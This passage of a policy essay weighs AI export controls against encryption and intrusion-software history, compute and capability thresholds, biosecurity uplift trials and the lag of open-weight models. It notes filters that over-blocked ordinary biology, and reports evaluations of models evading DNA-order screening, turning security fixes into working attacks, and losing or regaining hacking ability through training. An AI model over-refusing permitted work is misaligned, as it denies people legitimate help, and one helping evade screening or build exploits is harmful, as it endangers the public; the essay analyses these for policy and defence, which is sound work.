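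This wording also applied to defenders. Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a phone made in South Korea. To convince the manufacturer, the researcher may have to explain how an attack would bypass the phone's protections, and that explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Moussouris, who served on the US delegation that renegotiated the text, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the 2013 language inadvertently covered vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

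In May 2015, BIS published a draft US rule that would have required a licence for every destination except Canada. BIS would normally have refused a licence for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the manufacturer. The deemed-export rule would also have applied, so a company might have needed a licence before its American and Indian engineers could discuss an attack on their own network. More than 250 companies, researchers and others sent comments, most of them critical. BIS dropped the draft and went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. Other countries had already adopted the 2013 text, and Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty.

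In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the control on technology. They also narrowed the control on software, from anything that communicates with intrusion software to tools for commanding and controlling it.

| Activity | 2013 text | After the 2017 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Selling a foreign police force a system for running spyware on phones | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
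| Telling a foreign manufacturer how an attack on its phone works | Probably needs a licence | Exempt |
| Sending experts abroad details of an attack in progress | May need a licence | Exempt |
| Selling software that tests a client's defences with real attacks | Often needs a licence | Often needs a licence |
| Publishing attack code for anyone to download | Exempt | Exempt |

As with open-weight models, the law put the fewest restrictions on people who published everything. Under the 2013 text, a researcher could post an attack online without a licence but might have needed one to report it privately to the only company able to fix the flaw.

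In October 2021, eight years after the Wassenaar text, BIS issued a US rule that defenders could accept. It took effect in March 2022. The rule puts intrusion tools on the control list but includes a broad exception, called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, for most sales to most countries. The exception does not cover embargoed countries or most government customers in countries such as China and Russia, and exporters cannot use it if they know that the customer plans to break into systems without permission. This last condition is a purpose test like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

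Meanwhile, the Israeli company NSO Group sold its Pegasus spyware to governments in dozens of countries, some of which used it against journalists and activists. Israel is not a Wassenaar member, but it follows the group's lists and had licensed NSO's exports. The controls failed here largely because a government approved the sales, not because the software leaked.

Biosecurity testing now has a problem much like the one in the 2013 text. Developers test whether their models could help make a biological weapon, and many of the best testers are foreign. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that a licence to share controlled results with them can take a month or more, while companies want to finish testing in weeks. A developer could respond by leaving out the foreign experts or testing less. The Commerce Department's rules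 don't require a licence to share some of this biological information with people from the Australia Group's members, but the State Department's rules on military agents have no such exemption. Bloomfield and colleagues want exceptions for genuine safety tests. They would otherwise keep the controls, because the threat of a penalty also gives companies a reason to test their models.

### Do the two histories apply to AI?

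Encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. The government feared losing its ability to listen in on criminals and foreign states, and that loss was real, but releasing PGP could not directly start an epidemic. If a model could help someone start one, it would be reasonable to accept greater drawbacks to contain it.

Encryption was also much easier to make. Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely on his own, using published methods, and it ran on an ordinary home computer. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the largest AI companies' infrastructure spending at roughly $725 billion for 2026. Buyers of encryption software also had to receive a copy, which they could pass on, whereas the developer of a hosted model can keep the weights. The Commerce Department withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in one evening, which it could never have done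 with PGP.

The history of intrusion software is closer to the AI case, because the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders. It supports a narrower conclusion than the sceptics want, which is that controls on dual-use security tools need exemptions for defenders from the start. The June order repeated the mistake of leaving these out, and cut off hospitals and security teams along with everyone else.

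Sceptics reply that the cost of training will not keep models scarce for long. AEI's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* reports that a Chinese model released in June may match Mythos at cybersecurity, and that its developer reportedly trained it on Chinese chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) made a similar point, citing copies of large models that performed as well as the originals with far less computation. They also warned that attackers can extract information about a hosted model by studying its answers, so keeping the weights secret protects it only partly.

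The evidence on chips is mixed. In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, Feith notes that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have called limited access to advanced chips their main constraint. *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) finds that American chips helped Chinese developers catch up. If so, the gap has narrowed partly because of leaks in the controls, which stricter enforcement might have reduced. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can work at the right chokepoints but not on weights already published.

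The encryption controls also achieved more than their critics usually acknowledge. They never kept strong encryption from anyone determined to have it, but they probably delayed its everyday use by several years, which suited the agencies that relied on eavesdropping. For AI, even a delay of months could be valuable if defenders used the time well. Kapoor and Narayanan start from the same estimate but argue that if controls can gain only a few months, the urgent task is to build the defences.

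### What the defences involve

The sceptics' best example is finding and fixing software flaws. For years programmers have had free tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks it. These tools find far more flaws than a person could. Attackers can use them too, but defenders paid for much of their development and usually know their own systems better, so the tools have mostly improved security. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that AI could have the same effect. They admit that earlier transitions were painful, as when teenagers could knock major websites offline, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended today.

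Finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it and everyone installs the fix. In March 2017 Microsoft issued a fix for a Windows flaw that the NSA had been secretly exploiting. The NSA's attack code leaked in April, and in May criminals or spies used it to spread the WannaCry program, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NSA had failed to contain its tool, and two months had not been long enough for the hospitals to install a free update. AI could make this problem worse by finding flaws faster than software maintainers can fix them. In July 2026 the White House set up a clearinghouse to coordinate scanning, check reported flaws and decide which to fix first, according to Moussouris.

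In biology, the usual proposal is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. When a customer orders a sequence, the DNA company's software compares it with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff investigate any match and check who the customer is. This works whichever AI model the attacker uses, if any, as long as they have to buy the DNA.

Screening of DNA orders has an uneven record so far. In 2023 researchers at MIT, with the FBI's knowledge, ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped. A 2025 paper in *Science* showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software no longer recognised them. The researchers then helped repair the software, which went on to catch about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This is some of the best evidence that a defence can catch up with AI, although a small share of dangerous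 designs still got through, and better software doesn't help when a company doesn't screen its orders. Software that looks for known threats will also have more trouble with new ones. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) points out that scientists have already used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for several layers of defence.

Defenders also want access to the most capable models before attackers get them. Project Glasswing and the White House's voluntary review of new models both serve this purpose, and the review gives officials 30 days to examine the models' hacking abilities. But early access helps only while attackers lack the model, so this part of resilience depends on containing it for a while. Early access also leaves out most defenders, since most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, as Moussouris notes in Luta Security's post on the return of Fable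 5.

Money may be less of an obstacle than it was. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience. But the Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Launch* warns that private companies' incentives to prevent misuse could fall far short of the risk to the public. A DNA supplier that screens orders strictly pays for the staff and loses some customers, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Governments would have to pay for such defences or require them, so resilience needs regulation too, though of different companies than containment does.

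There is also no agreed way to tell whether overall defences are keeping up. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes assessing a whole country's vulnerability and resilience, because tests of a model's abilities predict its effects poorly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, find that American power, water and similar systems are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the government's record on resilience underwhelming. They blame a political system in which many bodies must cooperate and any one can block progress, whereas the executive branch can restrict a company on its own.

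Resilience also protects against some harms much better than others. A hospital with good backups can restore its records after a cyberattack, but a vaccine developed during an epidemic comes too late for people who have already died. The case for relying mainly on defences is therefore stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, where much more depends on preventing the first attack.

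## Can a dangerous capability be defined?

To prevent the first biological attack aided by AI, a government has to decide in advance which models could help with one. Officials cannot recognise a dangerous model by inspecting it, as they can with plutonium or plague bacteria, so a law on AI needs a test that serves as a proxy for the danger.

Lawmakers have four main options. They can name particular models, set a limit on training computation, test for the dangerous ability itself, or regulate large developers whatever models they make. Each will restrict some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

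| Test | False positives | False negatives | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Listed models that free ones have caught up with | Any model not yet listed | Weeks or months |
| Training computation | Large models with no dangerous ability | Efficient models, and models improved after training | Months for models near the line |
| Tested capability | Models that do well in tests but give little real help | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out | Years for the definition, months for the tests |
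| Company spending | Harmless models from large developers | Small developers, and people who adapt open-weight models | Several years |

### Naming models

The June order named two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A list of specific models is easy to follow and may contain few mistakes when first written.

A list naming only those two models would have been out of date in under three months, even if no other company had released anything. On 1 September Anthropic introduced Mythos 5.1, which matched or beat Mythos 5's hacking performance across the company's internal tests, according to its *System Card* (2026). Three weeks later it released Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes as performing at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a general purpose criterion that covers poisons missing from its schedules, but a list of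 AI models would have no such rule behind it unless lawmakers wrote one.

### A line at 10^26 operations

A compute threshold can apply before anyone has tested the model. BIS set the threshold for 4E091 at 10^26 operations, and California legislators chose the same figure for SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research shows that models above this threshold are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of the bill mostly defended the figure as a rough way to cover the next generation of leading models.

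Training compute becomes a rougher measure of capability as training methods improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites research on image recognition which found that the computation needed to reach 93% accuracy on a standard test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a model that takes C operations to train today could be matched t months later with C × 2^(−t/9) operations.

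Consider three imaginary language models. Model A can materially help someone make a biological weapon, and the other two eventually match it.

| Model | Operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| B, trained 18 months later with better methods | 3 × 10^25 | No |
| C, as first released | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| C, after further training that brings it up to A's ability | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |

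The computation required halves twice in eighteen months, so B needs a quarter of what A used. A developer could match A while staying below the threshold after about ten weeks. Image recognition may be a poor guide to language models, but Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall for AI in general, which would give a similar result of about 2.3 × 10^25 operations for B.

Whether C stays below the threshold depends on which computation the law counts. Its developer might have used 10^25 operations to have another model write practice problems for the further training. If those operations count, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and C is covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several such questions, including whether to count computation from a run that failed and had to restart. Two US states could reach different answers about the same model.

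Counts of training computation leave out the computation a model uses while answering. Many recent models work through a problem before they reply, and do better when they have longer. One of the first was OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini.

The threshold would also produce false positives, such as a video generator trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that contained no information about pathogens. Computation is getting cheaper, too. Pilz and colleagues report that the amount a dollar buys from AI chips has doubled about every two years, so a training run that costs $100 million now might cost $25 million in four years, when many more companies could afford it. California's legislators added a minimum training cost of $100 million to SB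 1047 to exclude these cheaper runs.

Regulators could move the threshold in either direction, depending on what they want to control. To keep controlling the ability that worried them about A, they would have to keep lowering it, to about 6 × 10^24 operations after three years, and regulate more developers each year. Raising it would let them cover only the leading models but leave models like B uncontrolled. Lowering it makes more sense for help with weapons, since a pathogen is no less deadly when better models exist.

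Even as training methods improve, governments can still use compute thresholds to decide which developers to watch for new dangerous capabilities. Pilz and colleagues argue that the developers who spend the most on computation will probably discover these capabilities first, because better methods help them as well as their smaller rivals. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a threshold in roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise and lets officials add models below the threshold.

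### Testing for the capability

A capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which stricter rules begin to apply, comes closest to the actual danger. Leading developers already use such thresholds in their own safety policies. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons:

- CB-1: the model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
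- CB-2: the model can replace the scarce experts whose skills are now the main barrier to developing new weapons of this kind.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 by having experts in biological and chemical defence plan catastrophic scenarios with it, mostly using a version without its trained refusals. The experts scored the model's uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few experts could provide). The biologists' median score was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it 0. With a panel this small, the result may depend heavily on whom the developer invites.

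The automated tests are more consistent but harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a virology exam on which human experts average 0.22. In another test, the model had to design DNA fragments that would get past the screening of DNA orders and still assemble into a virus. It met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the DNA would work.

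No formula turns these results into a decision. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model has reached CB-1, so it treats its leading models as if they had and applies safeguards and security to match. It judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because the model had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and often made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

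Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from 22 September, reaches the same two conclusions. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. In hacking, it did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every evaluation in the card. Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop new kinds of attack, but set its filters to block more than usual for now.

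A filter that blocks more requests also blocks more legitimate ones. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, but still refused dual-use work such as virology. The original filters had presumably blocked a lot of ordinary biology.

Outside testing does not yet provide an independent judgment on these thresholds. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent 10 working days testing whether Opus 5.5 was speeding up AI research (METR, 2026). METR states that it was not checking compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

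A developer can also rewrite its own threshold. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to refer to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies. The test is now whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new standard looks harder for a model to meet.

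### Would the tests catch a sudden change?

Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. In one exercise, teams used it on difficult scientific problems, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2.

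In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who reviews most major model releases, agrees with the decision but asks what score would have changed it. Mowshowitz expects that somebody will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and writes, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

CB-2 rests largely on what the models do badly, which seems a serious problem for a legal threshold because a weakness can disappear quickly. For example, a user might have a second model check the first model's calculations, or connect the first model to specialist software. The tests would miss the change unless evaluators had tried the same combination. A regulator could reduce the risk by choosing, before testing, lower scores that would trigger extra precautions. It would then have to act on partial evidence, and would probably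 restrict some models unnecessarily.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Exams test a model's knowledge, which may be very different from what a person can do with the model's help. Researchers can measure that help, called uplift, directly by comparing the results of people who have the model with those of people who don't. Such trials are slow and expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found in July that only one of seven major developers, Anthropic, had reported such a trial for biological weapons. Participants in Anthropic's trial wrote plans but did no laboratory work.

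*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The others had the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

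Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with AI did better at growing cells (69% versus 55%), but this difference fell just short of significance. That group also got further through most of the procedures. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

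So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With the numbers they got, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. That is good evidence against a tenfold effect in 2025, but it doesn't rule out a substantial one.

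The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Researchers at the biosecurity group SecureBio, working with RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models had often given wrong advice, such as recommending the wrong DNA fragments, and that 2026 models are more accurate. Wrong advice, as well as inexperience, therefore held the beginners back, and better models have removed part of the problem. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the full laboratory trial with the newer models.

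*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were about four times as accurate, and on three of the four sets with expert scores they beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the beginners using them, so the beginners weren't getting the most out of them. The contrast with the laboratory trial suggests that practical work was still a barrier in 2025, but *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on that barrier, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

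None of these results measures how much a trained scientist gains from using a model. An expert can already spot wrong answers, ask better questions and do the bench work, so a model might help an expert more than a beginner, or might add little to what the expert knows. This matters in practice because in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

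Even with a precise measure of uplift, lawmakers would have to decide how much is too much. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future version of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only informed opinion, but a legal threshold needs some such link between a test score and the harm the threshold is meant to prevent.

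### Uplift compared with what?

The size of any uplift depends on what people could do without the model. Hong and colleagues had to block even the AI summaries in search engines to keep their control group free of AI. That is the right baseline for measuring what AI adds in total, but hardly anyone works without AI now. A regulator judging a new model could compare it with the internet alone, with open-weight models, or with everything that competitors offer.

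Suppose beginners succeed at some dangerous task 10% of the time with only the internet, and each new model raises the success rate by 15% over the previous one. A law forbids any model that raises the success rate more than 20% above what people can achieve with existing tools. If those tools include the latest models, no release breaks the rule, yet after five releases the success rate has doubled to about 20%. If the baseline stays at the internet alone, the second release breaks the rule, and so does every later model of similar ability, even after people can download an equally good one for free.

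In June, Anthropic argued from a moving baseline when it responded to a minor bypass by showing that weaker models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The reply was fair in that case, but as a general rule it would let each developer excuse its model by pointing to other developers' models.

One compromise would be to include in the baseline only tools that nobody can withdraw, such as textbooks, public websites and open-weight models. Competitors' hosted models would not count, because a government could restrict them all together. A single open release of a highly capable model would still raise this baseline, and the law would then allow hosted models to do more too.

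CB-2 partly avoids the problem by comparing a model with human specialists, whose abilities change much more slowly than software does. But its threshold may be too high for weapons that don't require a world-leading specialist, so Anthropic also needs CB-1, which depends on what "significantly help" means.

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these difficulties when deciding whom the law covers. Their sample text applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past year, or plans to this year. They estimate that five to ten American companies produce frontier models. They compare their approach with financial regulation. Regulators approve medicines one at a time, but financial products change so quickly that many rules depend on the institution's size.

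If a law applied only to models with a proven dangerous capability, a developer could avoid it by not testing. A law that covered large companies whatever their tests found would remove that incentive. It could also address dangers that do not come from any single model. For example, somebody might use a company's very capable model, which contains little information about pathogens, together with a weaker one that contains a lot.

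The rule would also cover a company that spent $1 billion on a harmless shopping assistant, but that company could afford the paperwork. The false negatives are more worrying. If chips kept improving as Pilz and colleagues describe, and training methods improved as fast as they did for image recognition, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $22 million in three years. Smaller developers could then build models with abilities that once required a giant company. Fine-tuning an open-weight model might cost far less than $22 million.

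We also can't tell from a company's size which of its models are too dangerous to release. A sensible law might therefore use spending or computation to decide who has to test and report, and a capability threshold to decide which models face restrictions. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, partly follows this approach. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks, but the law lets them choose the thresholds.

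## Can a dangerous capability be kept from spreading?

A capability threshold binds only the developers that the law can reach. Suppose an American company withholds a model because it crossed the threshold, and four months later a foreign developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The law has delayed the spread by four months. Whether that delay justifies the restriction depends on how and how quickly capabilities spread, and on what defenders can do in the meantime.

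### Routes and regimes

A capability can reach new hands in at least five ways, and no regime deals with all of them.

| Route | What could stop or slow it | What would do little |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes the weights | Licensing that allows transfers only to registered holders | Export law, which generally exempts published weights |
| Someone steals the weights | Cybersecurity frameworks, especially with a required RAND security level | A purpose rule, which does not protect the file |
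| A rival trains its own model on the answers (distillation) | Monitoring by the developer that hosts the model | Controls on weights, since the rival never receives them |
| Another developer reaches the capability independently | Chip controls, or a treaty that restricts research | Domestic licensing, which stops at the border |
| Training becomes cheaper | A treaty whose limit on computation keeps falling | Any fixed compute threshold |

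Theft is the hardest route to observe. A foreign intelligence service that stole a model would have little reason to publish it, so the capability could spread without anyone outside knowing.

A rival can distill a model openly, through ordinary accounts, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. The National Security Policy Center (2025) concluded that distillation and open-weight models both fall outside any licensing regime. Most of the answers a rival collects would be ordinary code and explanations, not controlled technology.

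Model safeguards may limit what a rival can copy. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. K3 scored well on general tests but poorly on hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 attempts to exploit flaws in Chrome's software, while the best closed models averaged 20 out of 41. One plausible explanation is that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a rival could collect few answers of that kind, but Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking. Its next model did far better three months later, so any such protection was brief.

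Other developers can also reach a capability through their own research. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for the Chinese developer Z.ai's strength is that it is very good at its work. Its researchers released their first GLM model in March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Chip controls slow such developers but also give them a reason to use computing power more efficiently. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum that the company could not simply add more computing power, which "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency" (Fortune, 2026).

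As training gets cheaper, developers with far less money can eventually build the same capabilities. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to a set accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later another company said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. Pilz and colleagues therefore treat the time between when a harmful capability is first discovered and when it spreads as the critical period for preparing defences.

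### How far behind are open-weight models?

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long that period lasts. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score on a general index of ability to when an open-weight model matched it. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December no open-weight model had overtaken Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day and drops when someone publishes a better open-weight model.

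Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model according to Raschka, reached the level of Claude Fable 5. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December, 175 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. In June, the Commerce Department had treated Fable 5 as too dangerous for any foreign person to use. Less than six months later, anyone could download a model with a similar general score, though Ergo may not be as good at hacking, the ability that worried officials.

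Other researchers have measured hacking separately. The research institute Epoch AI keeps a running list of findings, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The British government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models in July for AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Measurement | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open-weight model | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
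| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best American open-weight model | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI regards the longer gap as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

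All these figures compare public releases. The lag since a company first had the capability in private is longer, possibly by months. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, deliberately or not, in which case the longer figure is more accurate.

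A general lag is also a poor guide to the lag in any particular dangerous capability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to a model from December 2025 in overall ability, but to one from February 2026 in hacking. Kimi K3 lagged further in hacking than it did overall. AISI adds that its results don't cover other capabilities, and there seems to be no comparable public figure for help with biological weapons. AISI also warns that open-weight models might not repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

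### What could defenders do in the time?

Suppose a control on the best hacking models holds for exactly as long as the lag. Defenders use such a model to search widely used software for flaws, which takes two weeks. The software's makers then take 90 days to write and test the fixes, the period that Google's security researchers normally allow before they publish a flaw. Hospitals and other slow organisations need another 90 days to install them. (Two months was too short for many hospitals before WannaCry.)

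The whole process takes 194 days. Slow organisations remain exposed for 194 − L − H days, where L is the lag in days and H is any head start defenders get before the model's public release. The White House's voluntary review could give defenders a 30-day head start if officials passed on what they found.

| Lag | Days exposed, no head start | Days exposed, 30-day head start |
|---|---|---|
| 64 days, as for Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability | 130 | 100 |
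| 4 months (about 120 days) | 74 | 44 |
| 7 months (about 210 days) | None | None |

On these assumptions, a typical hospital would have the fix before criminals have the model if the lag is seven months, but not if it is four. A control that added even two or three months to the lag would therefore be useful. Faster installation would also help, and it might be easier to achieve and would not restrict anyone's access to AI.

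The estimate is probably too optimistic, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can read the fix does not need a model good enough to find the flaw. For open-source software, the dangerous period may therefore start when the fix appears in the public code, however far behind the attacker's model is.

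Attackers also adjust faster than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes the view that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. The defenders' work never finishes, because each new closed model can find flaws that the last one missed, which restarts the 194-day period.

A delay of this length would do less against biological weapons. DNA suppliers could update their screening software in a few months, but a vaccine takes longer. Regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Nobody can start developing a vaccine for a pathogen that does not exist yet. A control on AI help with biological weapons would probably have to last for years to make much difference.

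### Where export controls can act after publication

Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. If that is right, a chokepoint has to be something people need to make the next model or to use the current one.

The best-known candidate for control is the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. American Action Forum reports that the United States, Europe and Japan account for 89% of the value added in the chipmaking machine industry. Limits on chips and machines can slow a developer's next model. They also make it harder to run or retrain the largest open-weight models, but they do little to restrict small ones. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

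The government can also act on the companies that make an open-weight model convenient to use. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes measures that Washington was considering. They included putting developers on the Entity List, which restricts their access to American goods and technology, as well as sanctions and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models. An industry letter opposed broad restrictions.

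These measures would affect honest users first. A clinic that rents Kimi from an American cloud company would lose access to it, while a criminal group could download the weights and rent chips elsewhere. Hosting companies might still be a useful chokepoint for the very largest models, which few people can run themselves, if the rule required the companies to check customers and watch for misuse instead of simply banning Chinese models.

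Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI. This is a serious objection to controls meant to keep the United States ahead. It matters less for controls meant to reduce hazards, because a delay can be useful even if China ends up with equally good models. US policy often mixes the two aims. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-weight models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Such legislation would affect whose models people download more than how dangerous those models are.

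### What developers of open-weight models hold back

A developer has the most control before it publishes a model's weights. The Reuters story *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data and from the tasks on which the model learns by trial and error, but kept general coding. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

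Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

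The cuts kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model, which it would otherwise have beaten, so Moonshot seems to have met its aim among open-weight models. But the cuts removed only 9.5 points of a 57-point improvement over K3. Most of the hacking ability apparently comes with being good at programming, and Moonshot could not remove that programming ability without ruining the product.

Other people could also restore some of the ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If later training can raise a score from 33% to 81%, someone with enough chips and the missing material could presumably raise it further. The cost of retraining a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters would stop most criminals but not a government.

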